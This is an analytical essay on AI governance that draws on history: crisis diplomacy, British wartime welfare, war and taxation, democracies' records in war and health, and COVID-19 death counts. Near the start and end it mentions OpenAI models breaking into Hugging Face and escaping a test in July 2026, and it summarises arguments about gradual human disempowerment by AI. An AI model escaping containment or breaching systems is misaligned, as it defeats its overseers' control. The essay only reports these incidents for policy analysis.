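*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the policy institute Chatham House, argues that any such plan is unlikely to get far in normal times, and that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside access to its models' weights and training. In the paper's view, better summits will not change this, but a disaster might, as Chernobyl led to new rules on nuclear safety and the crash of 2008 led to new rules for banks. The paper recommends that governments have draft treaties, technical tools and lines of communication ready in case a crisis comes.

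Smallpox is a partial counterexample to the idea that rival states cooperate only after a shock. No sudden disaster pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into the eradication campaign, since the disease had been killing people for centuries. But neither country had to give up anything it valued, so the case does not show that rivals would accept limits on their most powerful AI without a shock.

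The Baruch Plan is a bigger problem for the argument because it failed even though it followed a crisis. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made people take international control seriously, but it also convinced Stalin that he needed his own bomb. Similarly, if an AI model disabled a country's power grid, some governments could call for controls while others tried to get the model for themselves.

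Cooperation between rival states after a crisis therefore depends as much on what the crisis reveals as on its size. The Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986 showed that an accident in one country could contaminate its neighbours, and it revealed no advantage that other states would want to copy. Governments adopted a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents that September. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the two superpowers close to war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Even then, they banned only the tests they could verify, leaving out underground tests because those were harder to detect from abroad and the two sides could not agree on inspections.

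The scale of a disaster is not enough to make rival states agree. Despite the death toll from COVID-19, WHO's members did not adopt a pandemic treaty until May 2025. The United States, which was leaving WHO, stayed out of it.

Events since March suggest that Wilkinson and colleagues are right about strict limits but somewhat too pessimistic about smaller steps, which they accept are possible in narrow areas. The American and Chinese leaders agreed on their incident channel two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Burnham's announcement followed a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department that he said AI tools had probably enabled. This diplomacy did not require a catastrophe, though nobody can show that the incidents caused it.

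Their advice to prepare is better supported than their pessimism. The early-warning treaty after Chernobyl took only five months, partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before. Washington and Beijing could prepare their incident channel in the same way by agreeing on who answers a warning, which accidents to report and how quickly. They would not have to reveal how they train their models, and neither would fall behind by complying.

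## Why states needed their citizens healthy and fed

Rivalry between states made treaties hard to reach, but it also gave governments a reason to look after their own people. Armies of millions needed recruits fit enough to march, and the factories supplying them needed workers who were not hungry or ill. Harari objects to applying the twentieth-century record to AI because machines could replace soldiers and workers, removing this need.

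States' need for healthy citizens also gave those citizens bargaining power. A government that conscripts people has to worry about mutinies and strikes, so it may offer them votes or pensions, or tax the rich more heavily. In his 1955 lecture *War and social policy*, Richard Titmuss, a historian of British social policy, described how governments first worried about how many men they could raise for the military, then about how fit those men were and, from the Boer War onwards, about the health of the whole population.

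### The recruits of the Boer War

Britain fought the Boer republics of South Africa from 1899 to 1902 without conscription, and the army turned away many volunteers. Sir William Taylor, the head of the army's medical service, reported that 40 to 60 per cent of the men who tried to enlist were physically unfit. According to Bulkley's *The Feeding of School Children*, the war made defects that people had tolerated in citizens "appear intolerable in soldiers".

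In 1903 the government appointed the Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration, which reported the next year. The committee doubted the most alarming claims, because there were no reliable older figures to show whether the nation's health was getting worse. It also thought rejected recruits were a poor guide to the nation's physique, since the army attracted many men who could not find steady work. It likened using them this way to judging the nation's morals by its criminals. When 90 men from Glasgow factories tried to join the army or navy, recruiters accepted 85.

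Many children were badly underfed, though, including more than 120,000 in London, according to Derek Gillard's 2019 notes on the committee's report, now known as the *Fitzroy Report*. The anatomist D. J. Cunningham told the committee that children did not inherit the poor physique that poverty caused, so better living conditions could repair the damage within a generation or two. The committee recommended that the state feed undernourished schoolchildren.

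The war had put school meals on the agenda, but Parliament did not legislate until after the 1906 election. W. T. Wilson, a newly elected Labour MP, introduced the bill that became the Education (Provision of Meals) Act that December. The Act allowed but did not require local authorities to feed hungry pupils, and by 1910–11 fewer than a third had done so. Burnett, in *First World War*, estimates that some 200,000 children were getting free meals by 1914. The service was still small in 1935, when schools in England and Wales provided only 143,000 dinners a day.

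### Food and health in wartime Britain

That changed in the summer of 1940, after Germany defeated France and seemed likely to invade Britain. Titmuss's *Unfinished Business*, the last chapter of his official history of wartime social policy, describes how quickly ministers dropped their old objections. On 7 June, days after the evacuation from Dunkirk, they approved a daily pint of milk for every young child and every pregnant or nursing woman, at less than half the usual price. Poor families got it free. Within three months, 70 per cent of the 3.5 million people entitled to the milk were taking it. Schools served 130,000 dinners a day in July 1940 and 1.65 million in February 1945, enough for one child in three.

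The government also rationed food, controlled prices, and gave out orange juice and cod liver oil. In March 1942, to save shipping space, it ordered millers to leave more of the wheat grain in flour, which also made bread more nutritious.

Health got worse before it got better, as Titmuss's figures show.

| Deaths per 1,000 births | 1936–38 | 1939 | 1941 | 1943 | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
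| Infants, England and Wales | 56 | 51 | 60 | 49 | 46 | 43 |
| Infants, Scotland | 77 | 69 | 83 | 65 | 56 | 54 |
| Stillbirths, England and Wales | 39 | 38 | 35 | 30 | 28 | 27 |

Better medical care cannot explain much of the improvement after 1941, because the armed forces had taken more than a third of Britain's family doctors by the end of the war. Families were getting smaller, and many mothers had grown up healthier than earlier generations, but these changes were too gradual to explain a sudden rise in deaths followed by a sudden fall. Britain was lucky to escape serious epidemics, but Titmuss gave most of the credit to full employment and a better diet for poor families.

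His explanation is convincing, though he could not separate the effect of wages from that of rationing or milk. Some evidence also points the other way. Stillbirths in Scotland fell most among better-off families, who had the least room for improvement. More people caught tuberculosis, and workers claimed sickness benefit for short illnesses more often.

Blood tests give more direct evidence about the vitamin scheme. *Nutritional research in World War 2* describes how Oxford researchers compared pregnant women before the supplements with another group 15 months later. The share with low vitamin C fell from 78 to 20 per cent, and the share with low vitamin A from 63 to 38 per cent. But protein and iron levels fell, so the supplements did not make up for everything missing from the wartime diet.

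The best natural experiment came when sugar rationing ended in September 1953 and people began eating almost twice as much sugar. *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life* (Gracner, Boone and Gertler, 2024) compared adults conceived just before and just after that date. Those who had lived under rationing in the womb and as infants had up to 35 per cent less risk of type 2 diabetes and up to 20 per cent less risk of high blood pressure, according to USC Dornsife's *Restricting sugar before birth and in early childhood greatly reduces risk*. The government had not planned this benefit; it had rationed sugar to share out a scarce import.

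Military need does not explain everything the British government did. A 1940 law led to extra payments for more than a million pensioners, few of whom could fight or work in a factory. Titmuss thought shared danger had changed people's values. Bombs hit rich and poor alike, and the evacuation of city children had shown comfortable households how badly others lived.

### The Beveridge Report

In November 1942 the economist William Beveridge proposed a single system of social insurance in *Social Insurance and Allied Services*. Everyone of working age would pay in, and anyone who was unemployed, sick or old would receive a fixed benefit without a means test. The plan assumed that the government would also provide child allowances and a national health service, and prevent mass unemployment. Beveridge argued that the war was a reason to be bold, calling it "a time for revolutions, not for patching"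 (extracts, The National Archives). The report sold half a million copies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Social Insurance and Allied Services published*.

The war had raised soldiers' expectations, but it took an election to turn the plan into law. Winston Churchill's coalition would not promise to carry out all of it. Labour made that promise, won the election of July 1945 and passed the main laws over the next three years. By then the government no longer needed the soldiers to fight Germany, and the army was sending millions of them home.

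### Taxes and welfare in other countries

Mass war also seems to have made governments tax the rich. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that people usually give elections and working-class parties too much credit for this. When a state conscripted young men, most of whom were not rich, it became hard to deny that the rich should sacrifice something too. In the advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent, according to *Taxation as Compensation*, New Rambler Review's review of their later book. High inequality alone did not lead to higher taxes.

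In research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), Juliana Londoño Vélez similarly found that top tax rates rose substantially in wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served. Citizens' sacrifices were not the only reason, however. These wars were also extremely expensive, so governments would have needed more money even without arguments about fairness. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* adds that taxes on the rich rose much less in countries where the war had destroyed factories and other capital, because governments wanted owners to rebuild.

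Evidence on the welfare state is similar. Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022), in *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State*, found that Western countries tended to introduce or reform unemployment benefits soon after the First World War and family allowances soon after the Second. They also compared social spending in 18 countries for each year from 1950 to 1980, allowing for national income, the share of old people in the population, trade, left-wing parties in government and the age of each welfare state. Countries that had suffered a more intense war spent more until the late 1960s, but the difference had disappeared by 1980.

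The estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 18 countries. Some of the extra money was compensation for disabled veterans and war widows, not an investment in future soldiers. But the clusters of new laws are hard to dismiss, and they covered many people who had never fought.

### Reform without war, and war without reform

Several important reforms came in peacetime. Germany introduced health insurance in 1883 and pensions in 1889, largely because Chancellor Otto von Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from socialism. New Zealand began paying old-age pensions in 1898, and the United States created Social Security in 1935, during the Depression. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and built one of the world's most generous welfare states.

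Governments have also broken wartime promises. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, promised returning soldiers "homes fit for heroes" in 1918. His government planned half a million houses but cut the programme short in 1921.

In 1943, while Britain subsidised milk for its own children, a famine in Bengal, under the same government in London, killed about 3 million people. Sen's *Poverty and Famines* describes how officials and employers kept cheap grain going to Calcutta, where many people worked in war industries, while the rural poor starved. This fits the theory, since the authorities protected the people whose labour they needed, but that need did little to protect everyone else.

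The end of conscription provides only a partial test of the theory, because governments no longer needed conscripts but still depended on workers and the taxes they paid. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, but neither country dismantled its welfare state. Taxes on the richest people did fall. Obinger and colleagues find that the average top rate of inheritance tax has returned to roughly its level between the wars. Kenneth Scheve told Stanford in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that he does not expect the old top tax rates to return, because drones and professional soldiers are more likely than mass armies to fight future wars.

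### If governments no longer need people

AI might remove that dependence too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. Their argument about states runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army.
2. This gives governments a reason to educate people and keep them healthy. It also limits abuse, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders.
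3. Competition pushes companies and states to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better.
4. Most tax revenue then comes from AI profits, and machines do much of the work of officials, police and soldiers.
5. A government loses little by neglecting its citizens, who can no longer put pressure on it by striking or refusing to serve.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would feed people, they argue, but it would also make them dependent on the government at the same time as they lost influence over it.

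A simple inequality shows where the disagreement lies. A government that cares only about its own interests will keep one more person healthy if

$$tw+m+v>c$$

Here *w* is what the person will earn, *t* is the tax rate, *m* is the person's value to the armed forces, *v* is the political cost of neglecting them, and *c* is the cost of their care. In 1942, *w* and *m* were high for most adults. If AI pushed both towards zero, the state's incentive to provide that care would depend on *v*.

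Pensioners are the best evidence that *v* can be enough. Most no longer work or serve in the army, and many cost the government more than they pay in tax, but politicians protect their benefits because pensioners vote. Courts can also order a government to pay what the law promises. People who own shares would still have an income if their jobs disappeared.

These protections are real, but each has a weakness. Pensioners have always lived among workers who have a reason to support pensions, because they expect to grow old themselves. Courts rely on officials to carry out their orders. The richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most people could not live on the shares they own. Kulveit and colleagues also expect *v* to fall along with *w* and *m*. Elections might continue, but a government with automated police would have less to fear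 from ignoring the result or restricting the vote.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar conclusion from research on how democracies began. Rulers often extended the vote when they needed mass armies or educated workers, so he expects automating labour to threaten democracy and automating the military to add to the danger. But he finds little link between how well armed a country's citizens are and whether it is democratic, and doubts that fear of revolution was the main reason rulers shared power. If he is right, automated police would remove a less important safeguard than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

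The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI will advance without interruption while people gradually lose power. Voters who lost their jobs early on might interrupt AI's progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did.

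### The evidence so far

Governments still need people. In 2025 more than four-fifths of US federal revenue came from individual income tax and payroll taxes, most of it from wages. Workers' share of American business income fell to about 54 per cent that year, the lowest since records began in 1947, but the decline started around 2000, long before today's AI. That share will be worth watching, and Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how much of the economy AI systems account for and how many major company decisions they make.

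Armies also still need people. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, but both sides have struggled to find enough soldiers, and Russia pays recruits large bonuses. In 2025 Denmark extended conscription to women, Croatia voted to restore it, and Germany passed a law requiring young men to register their fitness and willingness to serve.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a warning about the future because the uses the company wanted to rule out, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, would make a government less reliant on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. That does not mean officials planned to use Claude in those ways.

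Citizens have more bargaining power now than they would after AI had replaced most workers, so what they obtain now matters. Lloyd George's housing programme depended on yearly spending, and ministers cut it once the danger of unrest had passed. The 1918 law that gave the vote to almost all British men and most women over 30 lasted, and Parliament later extended it. Norway's history also suggests that institutions can survive a change in the source of a state's revenue. It was a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969 and remained one after the oil money arrived.

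## Whether democracies did better than other states

Dictatorships also won wars, built sewers and vaccinated children in the twentieth century, so a list of democratic successes can't show that elections, parliaments or a free press produced them. Showing that requires evidence that democracies did better than other states with similar wealth, geography and luck. The comparison favours democracies on famine, though less strongly than Sen claimed. Researchers still disagree about war and health.

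### Winning wars

Democracies have won more than three-quarters of the wars they have fought since 1815, according to *Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam, 2002). *War and Constitutional Design* (Ginsburg, 2014) cites the book's win rate for wars that democracies started as over 93 per cent.

The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam give two explanations for why democracies win wars. The first is that democracies choose their wars carefully. A leader who may lose office after a defeat starts only wars that look winnable, whereas a dictator can use the police to stay in power after a defeat and so takes bigger risks. Elected leaders may also get better information, because the press can question their plans and officers are promoted more for merit than for loyalty. The second is that democracies fight better, because societies that value individuals produce soldiers and junior officers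 who show more initiative. Reiter and Stam reject the idea that democracies win because they are richer, draw more resources from their economies for war or rescue one another.

In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch (2002) counted the wars again and excluded those he considered unfair tests. In some, one side was more than twice as strong on most measures of power. In others, a dictatorship had supplied most of the winning side's strength, or one side had far more at stake. The table leaves out draws.

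| Wars since 1815 | Won by the more democratic side | Lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars between a more and a less democratic side | 36 | 15 | 71% |
| Only those Desch considers fair tests | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| All wars involving a clear democracy | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| Only those Desch considers fair tests | 6 | 3 | 67% |

The usual data count the Second World War as one democratic victory, but Desch divides it into three wars, none of which is good evidence that democracy helps states win. In 1940 Germany decisively defeated Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which together were about as strong as it was. The Soviet Union then contributed most to defeating Germany, whose army suffered about 75 per cent of its casualties on the eastern front. In the Pacific the Allies produced 13 times as much iron and steel as Japan.

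However, the recount leaves too few wars to settle the question. If both sides had equal chances, the more democratic one would win at least 12 of 21 wars about a third of the time. If its chance of winning were 71 per cent, it would win 12 or fewer about 13 per cent of the time. The record of 12 wins and 9 losses is therefore consistent with both. Removing the mismatches also removes some of the evidence for careful choice of wars, since a cautious leader would pick weak opponents. In the exchange that followed, *Democracy and Victory* (Desch, 2003), Reiter and Stam objected that cutting so many cases had skewed the results.

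Desch also argues that democracy has one of the smallest effects in Reiter and Stam's statistical model. One more point of democracy raised a state's chance of winning a war it had started by about 2.7 percentage points, while one more unit of military capability raised it far more. But these units are not comparable, because the democracy scale runs from −10 to 10, while capability is a share between 0 and 1, so one more unit of capability means going from no power to all of it. Ten more points of democracy would raise the chance of winning by roughly 27 percentage points, which is not small.

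His best argument is that a rich country protected by the sea, with strong allies, is more likely both to become a democracy and to win wars. Britain has won 35 of its 43 wars since 1648, or 81 per cent, and it fought many of them long before most adults could vote. France, which was easier to invade and was a democracy only on and off, won 18 of 31.

### Draws, defeats and Vietnam

The result also depends on what counts as winning. *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (Downes, 2009) put draws, including the Vietnam War, back into the data, and the advantage of democracies was no longer statistically significant. Lyndon Johnson's advisers expected escalation in Vietnam to bring a long and costly stalemate. Johnson did not expect to win either, but he escalated partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a domestic backlash and wreck his welfare programme.

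Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, calls Vietnam "perhaps an exception that proves the rule". He defends judging a war by which army achieved its military goals, because verdicts on the long-term benefits keep changing. The invasion of Iraq looked like a success for the United States in December 2003 and a disaster by 2005. Counting long-term results would also turn some dictators' victories, such as Germany's conquests in 1940, into defeats.

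This rule is sensible for a dataset, but it measures something narrower than what most people want to know, which is whether a war left them better off. Reiter also allows that leaders may start wars because the wars are popular, and Downes (2011) replies that this undermines the theory. The public may want a war that the generals expect to lose. If the theory can explain both a leader who starts that war and one who refuses, a list of wins and losses cannot test it. Downes adds that there is little evidence that public debate improves decisions about war, and cites critics who say the Bush administration manipulated the debate over Iraq.

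Other studies have tried to find out which features of democracies help them win wars. Henderson and Bayer (2013), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that military capability mattered most, then wealth, then democracy, though all three had some effect. Whether the pattern held outside the West depended on how they classified Israel. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015), in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, found that most of democracies' advantage comes from fighting in larger coalitions. Democratic institutions may be what attracts the allies, so this finding doesn't necessarily count against democracy.

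Two findings suggest that routine institutions matter more than voting. *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess* links military success to regular government budgets and finds no discernible effect from extending the right to vote. Ginsburg found that states whose constitutions involve the legislature in decisions about war use force abroad less often, but are no more likely to win once a war starts. His finding supports the idea that legislatures restrain leaders, but not the idea that they choose wars their country can win.

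Win rates also leave out the civilians killed in these wars. Downes found in *Restraint or Propellant* that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 civilians in a war.

Democracies have probably had some advantage in war, but much of it came from money, allies and geography. No study has shown that they win because voters make their leaders wise.

### Living longer

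Health data cover many more countries and years than war data and let researchers follow a country before and after it became a democracy. The largest such study is *The Relationships Between Democratic Experience, Adult Health, and Cause-Specific Mortality in 170 Countries*, published by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues in The Lancet in 2019. They compared each country that became a democracy with a mix of countries that had not, weighted to match its earlier health trend. They also used regressions to separate the effects of democracy from those of income.

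Ten years after the change to democracy, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was on average 3 per cent higher than the comparison predicted, or about 20 months more for a teenager who could expect another 55 years. The average country's gain in democratic experience (how democratic it had been over many years) over two decades was associated with about 10 per cent fewer deaths from heart and circulatory disease. When the researchers took free and fair elections out of their measure of democracy, its link with chronic disease and injuries disappeared.

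That last result is the study's best evidence that elections themselves matter. Countries that became more democratic did not grow richer any faster, so wealth alone does not explain the gains. But many poor countries record few of their deaths, so the study relied on estimates that statisticians had partly modelled from other information, such as income and education. Countries that become democracies also often change in other ways at the same time.

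*Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (Michael Ross, 2006), by contrast, found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths. Earlier studies had usually dropped any country with missing figures. Many of these were dictatorships, and some of them had done well at keeping infants alive, so leaving them out made dictatorships look worse than they were. Ross instead estimated the missing figures statistically, and he also allowed for lasting differences between countries. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but Ross thought most of the benefit went to people who were not poor.

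A later study of Africa suggests that Ross's conclusion was too strong. Masayuki Kudamatsu's *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012) used surveys from 28 countries to compare children born to the same mother before and after democratisation. Comparing siblings removes most differences between families, which national averages cannot do. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, about an eighth of its average level, where multiparty elections had replaced the country's leader.

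Bollyky and colleagues suggest that foreign aid could explain why some of these results differ. Foreign donors pay for vaccines and child health in dictatorships as well as democracies, which narrows the gap in infant deaths. Heart disease gets little foreign aid, and treating it requires clinics that a government has to fund every year. Democracy may therefore make more difference to problems that depend on a country's own budget.

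### Counting the dead from COVID-19

On official figures, democracies did worse than other states against COVID-19, which is surprising if democracies protect health. China had reported about 5,000 deaths when it dropped its strict controls in December 2022, while the United States had reported more than a million.

Some of that difference was real, because China had kept the virus out of most of its cities for nearly three years. But official counts are less reliable when a government wants to hide deaths or can't count them. Suppose a democracy loses 200 people in every 100,000 and records 90 per cent of the deaths, while a dictatorship loses 300 and records 40 per cent. The official rates are 180 and 120, so the dictatorship's death rate appears to be a third lower when it is actually 50 per cent higher. After China lifted its controls, it reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in five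 weeks. Outside researchers put the total for that winter at between one and two million.

Excess deaths are a better measure than official COVID-19 tolls, since a government finds it harder to hide a death than to change its stated cause. Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found in *Does 'Data Fudging' Explain the Autocratic Advantage?* (2022) that the gap between official and excess deaths was larger in autocracies, which accounts for at least part of their apparent success. But democracies undercount as well. The World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official COVID-19 toll, and the Indian government rejected the estimate. Many poor countries did not register enough deaths for anyone to calculate the excess directly, so modellers had to estimate it.

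*Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), the broadest comparison of countries in 2020 and 2021, found fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another, but no clear link between infections and how democratic a country was. The study, by a team that again included Bollyky, covered 177 countries and adjusted for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as the age of the population. If the link with trust is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent.

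It also found that official scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict how well a country would do. In 2019 the best-known index ranked the United States first and Britain second. Britain's public inquiry has since judged that the country responded too late.

Some evidence supports state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, as an explanation. *Covid-19 Mortality Is Negatively Associated with Test Number and Government Effectiveness* (Liang et al., 2020) compared 169 countries early in the pandemic and found lower death rates where governments were more effective and tested more people. The study used official death counts, and effective governments also count deaths more accurately, so the true link may be stronger than the one it found.

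Death tolls in the Covid-19 pandemic varied widely among democracies. New Zealand and Japan had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021, while the United States had more than 900,000 extra. All three hold free elections, so elections can't explain the gap. New Zealand and Japan are island countries, which can close their borders more easily, and people in the three countries also differed in age, health and willingness to follow advice.

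### How a record can flatter

The same problems affect the evidence on war, health and epidemics. Suppose, for example, that 20 democracies and 20 autocracies each face one crisis, and that 15 of the democracies and 10 of the autocracies contain theirs.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 14 of 16 contained | 7 of 8 contained |
| Poor countries | 1 of 4 contained | 3 of 12 contained |
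| All countries | 15 of 20 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Democracies do better than other states here only because more of them are rich. Rich countries succeed seven times in eight and poor countries one time in four, whether or not they are democracies. The gap between democracies and other states could also be due to chance. If all 40 countries had the same odds of success, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in seven.

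Suppose the democracies also ruled colonies, where they failed to contain four more crises. They would then have contained 15 of 24 crises, or 63 per cent. Britain's record looks much better without the Bengal famine of 1943. The standard lists of wars between states also leave out colonial wars. France lost in Indochina in 1954 and gave up Algeria in 1962 after nearly eight years of fighting, and neither war is among the 75 that Desch counted.

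Suppose also that three other democracies collapsed during their crises, and historians now remember them as dictatorships. Including them gives 15 out of 27, or 56 per cent. Germany was a democracy when the Depression began and a dictatorship by the time its economy recovered. The French parliament handed power to Marshal Pétain in July 1940, weeks after the country's defeat. A careful dataset, such as Reiter and Stam's, records what kind of government each country had at the time, but a book about how democracies survived the century is likely to draw its lessons from the ones that survived.

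Finally, if four of the 15 successes were close calls with an even chance of ending in disaster, two of them would have failed on average, leaving 13 successes out of 27, or 48 per cent. A table of outcomes counts the 1961 accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, as a success for American control of nuclear weapons. An American bomber broke up over Goldsboro that January and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

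These corrections would also lower the autocracies' 50 per cent, because autocracies too ruled subject peoples, collapsed and had lucky escapes. How far that figure would fall is unknown, so either group might have done better over the full record.

### A threat with no earlier instance

Averaging across cases assumes that they are roughly interchangeable, which Desch questions even for wars. Applying an average from wars and epidemics to AI systems that their developers cannot control is a much bigger extrapolation, because no country has yet faced a catastrophe of that kind.

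The absence of a disaster so far reveals very little. If the chance of a catastrophe is *q* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

$$(1-q)^n$$

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. That makes a constant risk above about 3.6 per cent a year hard to believe, because it would have left less than a 5 per cent chance of going that long without nuclear use. A risk of 1 per cent a year would have left a 44 per cent chance, so the record does not rule it out. The public has had chatbots like ChatGPT for only four years. By the same test, four years without a catastrophe rule out only risks above about 53 per cent a year, and that limit holds only if next year's models are no more dangerous than those of 2022.

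Near misses are therefore more informative than quiet years. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test in July 2026 did limited damage, but it revealed a way for containment to fail that a record of "no catastrophe" would have hidden. If companies have to report such events, investigators can study how many safeguards failed and what kept the rest from failing, as the engineer did for Goldsboro.

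On average, democracies' advantage is clearest for famine and adult health, where the same problem returns year after year and voters can replace a government that handles it badly. It is weakest for COVID-19, which spread around the world within months. Democracies may therefore have more of an advantage in handling a steady rise in AI-assisted fraud, which would be more like heart disease, than a sudden AI disaster, which would be more like the pandemic.

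If Reiter and Stam are right that elected leaders choose their wars carefully, it is because those leaders expect voters to punish them for a defeat. The company executives who make most of the decisions about training and releasing AI models don't face voters, so they don't have this reason to be careful.
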